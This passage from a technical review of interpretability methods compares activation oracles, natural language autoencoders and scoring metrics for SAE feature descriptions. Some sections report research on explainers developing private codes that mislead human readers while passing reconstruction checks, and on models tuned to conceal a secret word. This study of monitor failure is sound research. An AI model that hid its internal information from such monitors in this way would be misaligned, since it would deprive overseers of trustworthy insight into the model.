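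Similarity is the better explanation of Li and colleagues' results on features, but it may not explain everything. Even with the pre-trained projection, the 70B model remained 16 points behind the target on full activations. That gap could come from an imperfect projection or from some further advantage of being the same model, and we cannot tell these apart from this experiment.

The dispute mainly affects how much weight to give a model's description of its own features when combining explainers. The model is given the vector from outside, so its task resembles translation more than introspection. It can translate well without any special insight into itself, but describing its own features is no reason to let it overrule other explainers.

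### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles from tuned copies of the models under study. The prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the following formula adds each activation vᵢ to the activation hᵢ that is already at its placeholder:

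hᵢ′ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing vᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖hᵢ‖ gives it the same length as the activation already there. If hᵢ has length 10 and vᵢ has length 200, the formula shrinks vᵢ to length 10 before adding it. This lets the oracle handle vectors from many sources, but it also removes information about their strength, so the oracle receives exactly the same input whether a feature's direction was scaled to a weak activation or a strong one.

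Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about hidden instructions given to the model, yes-or-no classification questions, and predictions of the words just before or after an activation. They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracles named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

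The input format also accepts SAE features. The team tried adding feature descriptions to the training data, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity, so they left the descriptions out. The oracles' published successes therefore mostly concern activations. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that the oracles often guess wrongly without expressing doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares ways of adding a confidence estimate, which a later section discusses.

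### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid much of this requirement by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, both made from copies of the target model. The verbaliser converts an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate of h. Training minimises the average squared error:

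L = average of ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The team reports the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect.

Untuned copies produced nonsense, so the team first had Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarise the preceding text, and trained both parts on those summaries. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The team then trained the two parts together, rewarding the verbaliser for texts that the reconstructor could use and penalising it for drifting too far from its earlier writing style. The final scores were 0.6 to 0.8.

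In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the second, the NLA's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then changed its rhyme accordingly only about half the time, but this is still good evidence that the text contained information about the model's plan.

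Rebuilding an activation is still a weak test of whether a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a related point mathematically. If the verbaliser always wrote "war" for peace and "peace" for war, and the reconstructor always swapped them back, the reconstruction score would not change, but a human reader would be misled.

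Such private codes can arise in practice. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained verbalisers and reconstructors on synthetic data with known answers. The pairs consistently came to depend on false wording. The share of claims that supported the reconstruction was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true. Denamganaï tested NLAs for two real models and found signs of a private code in one.

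NLAs also have a narrower scope than a feature catalogue. Each one learns from full activations at a single layer, whereas SAE features are isolated directions from many layers. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that an NLA trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B recovered six secret words more reliably from earlier layers. An NLA can therefore sometimes work outside the layer it was trained on, but this doesn't show that it would work on a single feature.

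### Invented detail and safe generalities

Self-descriptions often get the topic right and the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, an NLA might name a king the text never mentions. They found that claims recurring at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A feature has no neighbouring tokens, so this check can't be used on feature descriptions.

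Denamganaï measured how much this matters to someone relying on the descriptions. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two claims. Another language model then ranked the accounts using different kinds of evidence. Scores ran from 0% for unrelated evidence to 100% for a perfect ranking. The conversation itself gave 92% to 100%. An NLA's description gave only 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, and an activation oracle's answer gave 19%. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, scoring 58% to 74%.

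Oracles also give answers when they have little evidence for them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on 1,560 short texts, with one question about each text's gist and one about a detail. An oracle for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 99.9% of the questions but scored only 0.38 out of 1 on gist and 0.47 on detail. SelfIE answered 98% and scored 0.11 and 0.13. Zhao and colleagues scored 0.59 and 0.62 with a system that first reconstructs the text and then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction, although 28% of the reconstructions were highly repetitive.

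An explainer can avoid false details by writing something too general to be wrong. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a text names an awards show, its date and its host, but the description is only "an award ceremony was held". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem vagueness and attributes it partly to the training data, in which many questions are about specific details of a user's prompt instead of the model's own reasoning.

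Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for true claims and penalised it for false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made its claims substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. A vote-counting method would need to guard against vague descriptions, because one such as "text about organisations" is consistent with almost any other explainer's account of the business-and-war feature.

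### Reconstructing the text

Some correct answers may come from the surrounding text and contain little information about the model's own processing. An explainer might recover the passage from the activation and then answer questions about it, as any outside reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this text inversion. Barez and colleagues cite work showing that explainers can pass standard tests without access to the target's internals.

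Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by tuning models on facts about 100 fictional people. They gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for details that the name doesn't reveal, such as the person's favourite food. For the open-weight models, the oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% without oracle training. They were therefore using information beyond the text, but not very reliably.

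NLAs have a direct incentive to repeat the text word for word, because this could help rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing found that early in training, an NLA got better at identifying the historical period of a book and mentioning plausible methods for solving a maths problem, but it then got worse at both even as reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the NLA was replacing useful information with details that helped reconstruction more.

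The same study also provides evidence that NLAs do more than copy. Qwen3-8B was usually better at judging an author's age or native language, or a book's period, when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. The text did contain this information, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 inferred it much more accurately from the text alone. The NLA apparently expressed information that Qwen represented internally but could not readily report.

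Descriptions seem to be worse at explaining why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing asked whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved performance, and they suggest that the activations may contain little information about whether the hint caused the answer. Denamganaï's results suggest a different explanation, at least for two other models. A linear probe could detect from the activation that a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

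### Blind spots and borrowed words

An explainer can also be unreliable about one concept while working well on others. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained an oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf".

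The effect was clearest in models that were trained only on the secret-word game and would give hints. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on the matching model only 35%. Linear probes could still detect the word inside the matching oracle, so the information had reached the oracle but did not appear in its answer. One plausible reason is that a concept present in every training example does not help the oracle tell the examples apart, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The gap was smaller for models trained to refuse to discuss the secret, and every oracle did worse on them.

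Such a blind spot would barely affect an oracle's average accuracy over thousands of features, but it would matter a great deal to someone looking for features related to that concept. When the oracle didn't mention the concept, that would be only weak evidence that the feature was unrelated to it.

The opposite error occurs when an explainer adds a concept that it tends to produce regardless of the feature. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described how tuning models on different target words changed their activations. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models tuned on other words, so the high success rate for the "book" model was partly an artefact. This explainer's vote for "book" as the meaning of a feature should count for much less than its vote for a word that it rarely produces by mistake.

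## Can testing a description against the model settle a disagreement?

Unlike most crowdsourced labels, a description makes predictions that researchers can check by running the model on new text. Suppose one explainer describes a feature as "competition between companies" and another as "comparisons between things". A table of rainfall in different cities should activate the feature only if the broader description is right. Researchers need thousands of such checks, so they use the scorer to identify which texts fit a description. The result depends on the scorer, the choice of texts and the formula that turns the answers into a score.

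### Five ways to score a description

The last column of the table gives the expected result for a description that has nothing to do with the feature.

| Score | What the scorer does | How its answers become a number | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts how active the feature is at each token | Correlation between predicted and actual activations, from −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Detection | Picks out the passages that should activate the feature | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
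| Fuzzing | Reads passages with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marks are on the right tokens | Accuracy, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Purity | Rates how clearly each passage expresses the description | Average precision, from 0 to 1 | Roughly the share of passages that fit the description |
| Intervention | Judges how likely the description is, given text that the model wrote with and without the feature amplified | Average rise in log probability | About 0 |

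OpenAI's researchers used simulation on GPT-2 XL in 2023. Paulo and colleagues introduced detection, fuzzing and intervention scoring, and Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced purity in *FADE*.

In an example from Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt, the scorer checks five short passages against the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The table below uses the prompt's sample answer as a stand-in for the feature's true behaviour and adds two imaginary scorers, one that takes the description to mean any football position and one that takes it to mean only tight ends.

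| Passage | Feature active? | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tight end for the Patriots | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* | No | No | No |
| A college team's defensive end | No | Yes | No |
| Videos that are not eligible for adverts | No | No | No |
| A tackle and a guard | Yes | Yes | No |

The broad reader finds both active passages and rejects two of the three inactive ones. Averaging the two success rates gives (2/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. The narrow reader scores (1/2 + 3/3) / 2 = 0.75. A scorer that always answered yes would get (2/2 + 0/3) / 2 = 0.5. Both readers use the same description, so the difference between 0.83 and 0.75 comes entirely from how they interpret it.

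A real test uses many more passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 active and 100 inactive ones per feature. Their pipeline's descriptions had a median detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions. But the two groups' scores overlap. A quarter of the random descriptions scored above 0.58, and a quarter of the pipeline's descriptions scored below 0.63.

Fuzzing checks tokens while detection checks passages, and the same description can score differently on each. Paulo and colleagues' explainer described one feature as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could easily confirm that a marked "is" was a linking verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains such a verb and the description didn't specify which ones activate the feature.

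For purity, the scorer rates how well each passage fits the description as 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the uncertain 1s. They then rank the remaining passages by the feature's activation. For each passage that fits, they calculate the share of passages up to and including that rank that fit, then average these shares. If the fitting passages are in first, second and fourth place, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92. A high score means the feature's strongest activations are mostly on the described concept. *FADE* combines purity with three other scores. Two of these are clarity and faithfulness. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reimplements the scores, clarity measures whether texts written from the description activate the feature, and faithfulness measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model write about the described concept. *FADE* concludes that relying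 on a single score often gives an incomplete or misleading picture.

The intervention score has the following formula:

S = average of [log P(description | text written with the feature amplified) − log P(description | text written normally)]

If the probability of "war" rises from 1% to 4% after the scorer reads the amplified text, that passage contributes log 4, or about 1.4. Paulo and colleagues used 30 prompts per feature and let the model continue each one for up to eight tokens. Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they fixed the size of the effect rather than the activation.

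Testing a description costs more than writing one. By Paulo and colleagues' figures, detection with Llama 3.1 70B costs $588 per 100,000 features, about 30 times as much as writing the descriptions, and simulation costs at least $3,600.

### Do the scores agree with each other?

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 descriptions using several methods, including fuzzing, detection and simulation, and calculated rank correlations between the scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the descriptions in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Fuzzing correlated at 0.73 with detection and 0.75 with simulation, but detection and simulation correlated at only 0.44. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fit particular passages. Fuzzing matched these ratings best, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59.

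Paulo and colleagues also report a "slight negative correlation" between fuzzing and intervention scores. They used fuzzing to score descriptions based on activating texts, and intervention scoring for separate descriptions based on the words that the feature promotes. Features that were hard to describe by their triggers therefore tended to be slightly easier to describe by their effects, but the experiment does not show that a description that is good at predicting triggers tends to be bad at predicting effects. The evidence is also weak, because the text gives no coefficient and the main result comes from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The team found little correlation in early layers, where intervention scores were low for nearly every feature, or in the last layer.

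### What happens when researchers repeat a test?

A score can settle a disagreement only if it would come out about the same in a repeat of the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They used SAEs for two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. Google's Gemini Flash did all the scoring. The team changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

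- the corpus, which was the Pile (a mixture of general text), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or GitHub code
- the draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 most strongly activating passages they used, with five draws per feature
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each description

They summarised the results with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

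ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the conditions change. If every feature keeps its own score across conditions, the ICC is 1. If one feature's scores vary as much as scores from different features, the ICC is about 0, and sampling error can make the estimate slightly negative. By the convention the team followed, values above 0.75 are good and values below 0.5 are poor. The table gives Pythia's result first and Apertus's second.

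| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description barely changes its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the scores depend on the description's meaning. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made the scores more consistent, but detection's ICC was still 0.87 when GPT-4o mini wrote them.

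Changing the passages has a much larger effect. For one Pythia feature, the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", appears in three of the five draws, with simulation scores of −0.01, 0.25 and 0.73. A researcher who ran the test only once could have judged the description useless or very good, depending on the draw.

The near-zero ICC for simulation may partly reflect how the team made the draws. The average simulation score on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, and the averages on Apertus rose and fell in almost the same pattern. Each average covers well over 100 features, so luck in choosing passages should mostly have cancelled out. Something common to all the features, such as how strongly the chosen passages activated them, probably changed from draw to draw. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because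 a shift that affected every feature equally would leave their ranking unchanged, and the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance.

The average detection score can stay stable while the ranking of features changes. On Pythia, the average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 across the five draws, but on average fewer than one of the top ten features in one draw was also in the top ten of another. When only the wording changed, about nine of the ten stayed in the top ten. The ranking was unstable partly because the test was coarse. With ten active and ten inactive passages, scores move in steps of 0.05, and most features were within a step or two of each other.

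Fuzzing was unreliable under every change, although it had matched human ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' study. The difference probably comes from how the teams ran the test. Van der Ben and colleagues' average fuzzing scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than chance, while Paulo and colleagues' median was 0.76. When scores are near chance for most features, they contain little information to reproduce.

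Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may really behave differently on code and on encyclopaedia articles. Even so, the four pipeline choices together affected every score more than the SAE's design did, in both models, so the team warns against comparing SAE designs using only one corpus and one draw.

Detection scores have a high ICC across explainers (0.747 and 0.846), which means that a feature's score depends little on which explainer wrote the description. This is useful for finding features that are easy to describe, but it is little help in choosing between two descriptions of the same feature, which requires a score that reliably separates them. Paulo and colleagues also found similar median detection scores for descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.75), Llama 3.1 70B (0.74) and a human (0.74).

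Testing on more passages would make the scores more precise. If a description's true accuracy is 0.75 and the passages are independent, the standard error is about 0.10 with 20 passages and about 0.03 with 200. Two descriptions whose accuracies differ by 0.05 are indistinguishable in the smaller test and still hard to separate in the larger one. Testing both on the same passages reduces the noise in the comparison, because an unusually hard passage affects both scores.

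Van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the scorer, but other studies suggest that scores from capable models are fairly similar. In *C2R* (2026), a study of SAE training, detection-style scores from GPT-5-mini and the larger GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, but scorers that agree can still share a misreading.

### Scores that reward the wrong description

Van der Ben and colleagues point out that they measured reliability, which is whether a score is repeatable, and not validity, which is whether it measures how good a description is. A test could be reliable without being valid if it gave the same high score every time to a description that is far too broad.

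Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, looked for this kind of failure. They begin with an imaginary neuron that is active on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of pictures activating the neuron that fit the description, is a perfect 3/3 for "animal" as well as for "pet". Precision, the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron, is a perfect 2/2 for "dog". Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description by the number that do either. Only the correct description, "pet", gets a perfect IoU of 1, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" gets 0.5.

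The team turned this idea into two sanity checks for 18 metrics. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of a neuron's correct positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they randomly added positive labels to the correct ones until there were twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad. A metric passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. Only five clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

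The failures mostly involved rarely active neurons, which is a serious problem for SAE features. Suppose a feature is active on 10 passages out of 10,000, and an overly broad description fits those 10 and 10 inactive ones. IoU falls to 10/20, or 0.5. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and inactive passages as detection does, is (10/10 + 9,980/9,990) / 2 = 0.9995. A detection test with 100 randomly chosen inactive passages would include any of the 10 wrongly matched ones only about one time in ten, so the broad description would usually get a perfect score.

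Simulation scores have a similar weakness when researchers use the standard shortcut of testing on a mix of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. Correlation passed both checks when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled inputs evenly, but it failed the extra labels test when they used the shortcut. They suggest this is why the 2023 re-test of GPT-4's neuron explanations found high error rates even among explanations with very high simulation scores.

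Tests in which a language model writes new texts from the description, such as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, have the opposite bias. If a feature responds to business competition in general, sentences written from "hostile takeovers" will still activate it, and the test won't reveal the triggers that the description omits. The choice of test could therefore decide a dispute between a narrow description and a broad one, because detection with random inactive passages would tend to favour the broad one, while tests on generated text would tend to favour the narrow one.

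Using both kinds of test and harder inactive passages would help. Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing inactive passages that activate features with similar directions, and cite work in which a significant fraction of descriptions could not be used to tell such features apart. The metrics that passed the sanity checks need a sample in which active passages are as rare as in ordinary text. If one passage in 1,000 activates a feature, the scorer has to read about 100,000 passages to see 100 active ones.

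Even a good metric makes mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, including those in a model's final layer, where training assigns each neuron a class. They measured how consistently each metric scored correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0 for guessing. Correlation did best at 0.88, while the version with the sampling shortcut got 0.66 and recall got 0.67. SAE features are probably harder, since nobody assigned them a meaning in advance.

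### When the feature is patchy

A description that looks correct can also fail a test because the feature is inconsistent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to those known to activate it. In their example, GPT-4.1 reads passages that activate a feature for watermelons and writes new passages about watermelons, and the researchers measure how many of the new passages activate the feature.

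They deliberately left descriptions out of the process. If a new text written from a description does not activate the feature, either the description is wrong or the feature is patchy, and the test cannot show which. Writing new texts directly from the activating passages avoids this ambiguity. In early trials, adding automated descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

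The main experiment began with 10,000 features from a Gemma-2-2B SAE that has about a million. The team kept the 2,061 that were active often enough and stayed active on shortened passages. A smaller version of GPT-4.1 wrote ten new texts for each feature. Most features had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

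People who did not know where the texts came from compared the language model's new texts with known examples of each feature. They judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature, and 83% of those that did activate it, to be indistinguishable from the known examples. Poor writing by the language model therefore explains few of the failures.

One known cause is feature absorption. An SAE may have one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, and training for sparsity can leave the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. "Mathematics" is then a reasonable description, but "mathematics except algebra" would be more accurate. An explainer given only passages that activate the feature has no evidence of that exception.

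About 6% of the well-described features had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, but this may be an underestimate because the team excluded rare features and those that need longer passages. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Two explainers could both correctly identify the theme of a low-sensitivity feature's active passages, and their descriptions would still fail on new text.

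### From test scores to an anchor set

A method for combining explainers can therefore treat test scores as noisy evidence about a description. Very low scores on several tests are a good reason to doubt a description, but a small difference between two descriptions' scores means little. Researchers also need an anchor set to find out how often each explainer is right. This is a small sample of features whose descriptions they have checked with a trusted procedure that takes more work. The procedure could include several draws of passages, passages that nearly fit the description but don't activate the feature, a separate test of the feature's effects, and human review.

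Human reviewers can be fairly consistent if the question is simple. In Liu and colleagues' blind review of DAFI's descriptions, the two researchers agreed on 92.5% of the pass decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When classifying how a feature's triggers related to its effects, they agreed on only 70%, with a kappa of 0.58. Anchors for questions like that would need more reviewers or a way to mark answers as uncertain.

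The choice of features also matters. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read descriptions of features from a medical search model and predicted whether particular passages would activate them. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages, but the researchers had chosen the features from the 60 with the highest automated scores. The result is good evidence that people can use the best descriptions, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary description is wrong. An anchor set for estimating reliability has to include a random selection of features, some of them difficult.

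The sample of checked features also has to be large enough. If an explainer is right about the triggers of 32 out of 40 randomly chosen features, its estimated accuracy is 80%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a good explainer from a poor one, but not to compare two good ones or to measure accuracy separately for each layer. In an SAE with 16,384 features, 16,344 would still have no checked answer.

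## When two descriptions differ, is one of them wrong?

An anchor set can show how often an explainer is right only if each feature has a right answer. Crowdsourcing models similarly assume that all annotators answer the same question about an item and that the question has one true answer. Braylan, Marabella and colleagues (2023), in *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations*, advise caution about combining labels when annotators share a bias, when the question is ambiguous, or when many different answers are equally valid. All three problems can affect feature descriptions.

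Researchers who study human labelling distinguish errors from legitimate disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines annotation errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as misunderstanding the instructions, and contrasts them with variation from real ambiguity. It cites a study of two human preference datasets, where over 30% of examples contained disagreement but fewer than 25% of those disagreements were purely errors. The share of errors could be very different when feature descriptions disagree, but the same distinction applies.

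### Five kinds of disagreement

| What differs | Example | Can both descriptions be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Competition between companies" and "rivalry among firms" | Yes, they mean the same thing |
| Level of generality | "Competition between companies" and "hostile takeovers" | Yes, but one may be too broad or leave out triggers |
| Question | "Business competition" (what triggers the feature) and "war" (what it promotes) | Yes |
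| Several meanings | "Quantities" and "personal experiences", for a single neuron | Yes, each covers part of the neuron's behaviour |
| Real error | "Competition between companies" and "football results", for a feature that is inactive on football results | No |

Crowdsourcing models lower an annotator's estimated reliability whenever its vote differs from the true answer, which makes sense only when the difference is a real error. In the other four cases, an explainer can describe its evidence perfectly and still be rated less reliable.

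A description can be bad because of the feature rather than the explainer. Kim and colleagues distinguish cases where the description misses a shared spelling pattern or topic from cases where the feature's activating texts have no coherent pattern. A better explainer could fix the first kind. In the second kind, every specific description is wrong, so a vote should include the option that the feature has no clear theme.

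Confusing what triggers a feature with what the feature affects is especially damaging, because the two often differ. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each feature, they listed the top 20 tokens from vocabulary projection and calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the tokens on the list. Few features scored high on both. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores in the last third.

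One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and made the model write about hair, but its input score was 0. None of the tokens that activated it most strongly were among the projected words for hair. An observational explainer would therefore probably describe something else, and that description could also be right.

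A vote that ignores this difference can make a correct explainer look unreliable. Suppose three observational explainers describe what triggers each of 100 features, one intervention explainer describes each feature's effect on the output, and all four are always right. Suppose also that the trigger and the effect have different meanings for 70 of the features. The majority always chooses the trigger, so the observational explainers appear to be right about all 100 features and the intervention explainer about only 30. A model that learns reliability from agreement would therefore give little weight to the only explainer that was right about the outputs. More features would not help, because the disagreement is systematic.

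### One description for many features

Differences in generality are harder to judge, because a broad description can be true without being very informative. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* examined 722 features that experts had described by hand, from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The experts used only 235 distinct descriptions. They gave 82.1% of the features the same description as at least one other feature, and 40.3% the same description as at least nine others. They used the most common description, "plural nouns", for 101 features.

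The paper measures how well the descriptions identify features with the following formula, where N is the number of features and nₐ is the number that have description a:

information = log₂ N − sum over descriptions of (nₐ / N) · log₂ nₐ

Identifying one feature among 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. A unique description supplies all 9.50 bits. "Plural nouns" leaves 101 possibilities, or 6.66 bits, so it supplies only 2.84. Averaged over all features, descriptions supply 6.65 bits. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features.

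"Plural nouns" could still be a correct description of these features. The experts also noted that some of them are active in algebra, others in scientific text or in certain positions in a sentence. If one explainer wrote "plural nouns in algebra" and two wrote "plural nouns", all three could be right, but a vote on exact wording would reject the most informative answer. Agreement on a description as broad as "plural nouns" is also weak evidence that the explainers have identified what distinguishes the feature.

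Ordinary detection tests do not reveal the problem. If two features are active on the same test passages, the same description gets the same score for both. The paper proposes a discrimination score instead:

1. Find other features that are active on many of the same texts.
2. For each of these neighbours, pair texts that activate only the target feature with texts that activate only the neighbour.
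3. Have a language model estimate from the description how likely the target feature is to be active on each text.
4. Calculate how often the target's text gets the higher estimate.

The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, no better than guessing, when tested against another plural-noun feature. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a detection score. An option that takes less compute is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same description. This is crude, because rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" would avoid the penalty.

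The paper did not test the discrimination score on real descriptions. Its data come from human descriptions that average about three words, and the 15 most common all concern grammatical number or gender, so a more varied sample of features might overlap less. The paper predicts that automated descriptions collide at least as often, but it did not measure this, and explainers that write full sentences would repeat each other's exact wording less often.

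### One feature with several meanings

Sometimes a feature has no single theme. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes five descriptions per feature. The method collects 1,000 excerpts that strongly activate the feature, sorts them into five groups by similarity, and has a language model describe each group. OpenAI's researchers had labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of it included quantities, personal experiences and the articles "a" and "an".

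To test each description, the team had a language model write texts based on it, then compared the feature's activation on those texts with its activation on ordinary text. The score, AUC, is the probability that the feature is more active on a text written from the description than on an ordinary one, so chance is 0.5. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of PRISM's five descriptions averaged 0.85, while OpenAI's single description averaged 0.64.

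Picking the best of five descriptions after the test gives PRISM an advantage. When the team gave each neuron five descriptions of other neurons, the best of them still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's description of the right neuron. PRISM's five real descriptions also averaged 0.65. But the best of the real descriptions scored 0.85, which is good evidence that at least one of the five usually matched something the neuron responded to.

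PRISM had no such advantage on SAE features. On Gemma-2 features, its best description scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' pooled-evidence descriptions, and on GPT-2 small both scored 0.57. PRISM's five descriptions of a Gemma feature tended to resemble each other more than its descriptions for other models did. Having several meanings is therefore probably a bigger problem for neurons than for SAE features, although these low scores may mean that none of the descriptions were very good.

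When a feature has several meanings, the correct answer is a list. A voting system should be able to accept both "quantities" and "personal experiences" without treating either as evidence against the other. It also has to penalise wrong entries, or an explainer could improve its record by listing as many guesses as possible. PRISM does not solve this, because it always writes five descriptions, even for a feature with one meaning.

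### Features that depend on the training run

A feature can have a clear meaning and still be missing from another SAE for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their initial values, and matched features across them by the similarity of their directions. Only 30% of features had a close match across seeds in SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in smaller SAEs for Pythia-160M. When the researchers compared nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one SAE.

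Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more overlap among 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, all trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of them, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The SAEs' smaller size may partly explain the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between smaller SAEs.

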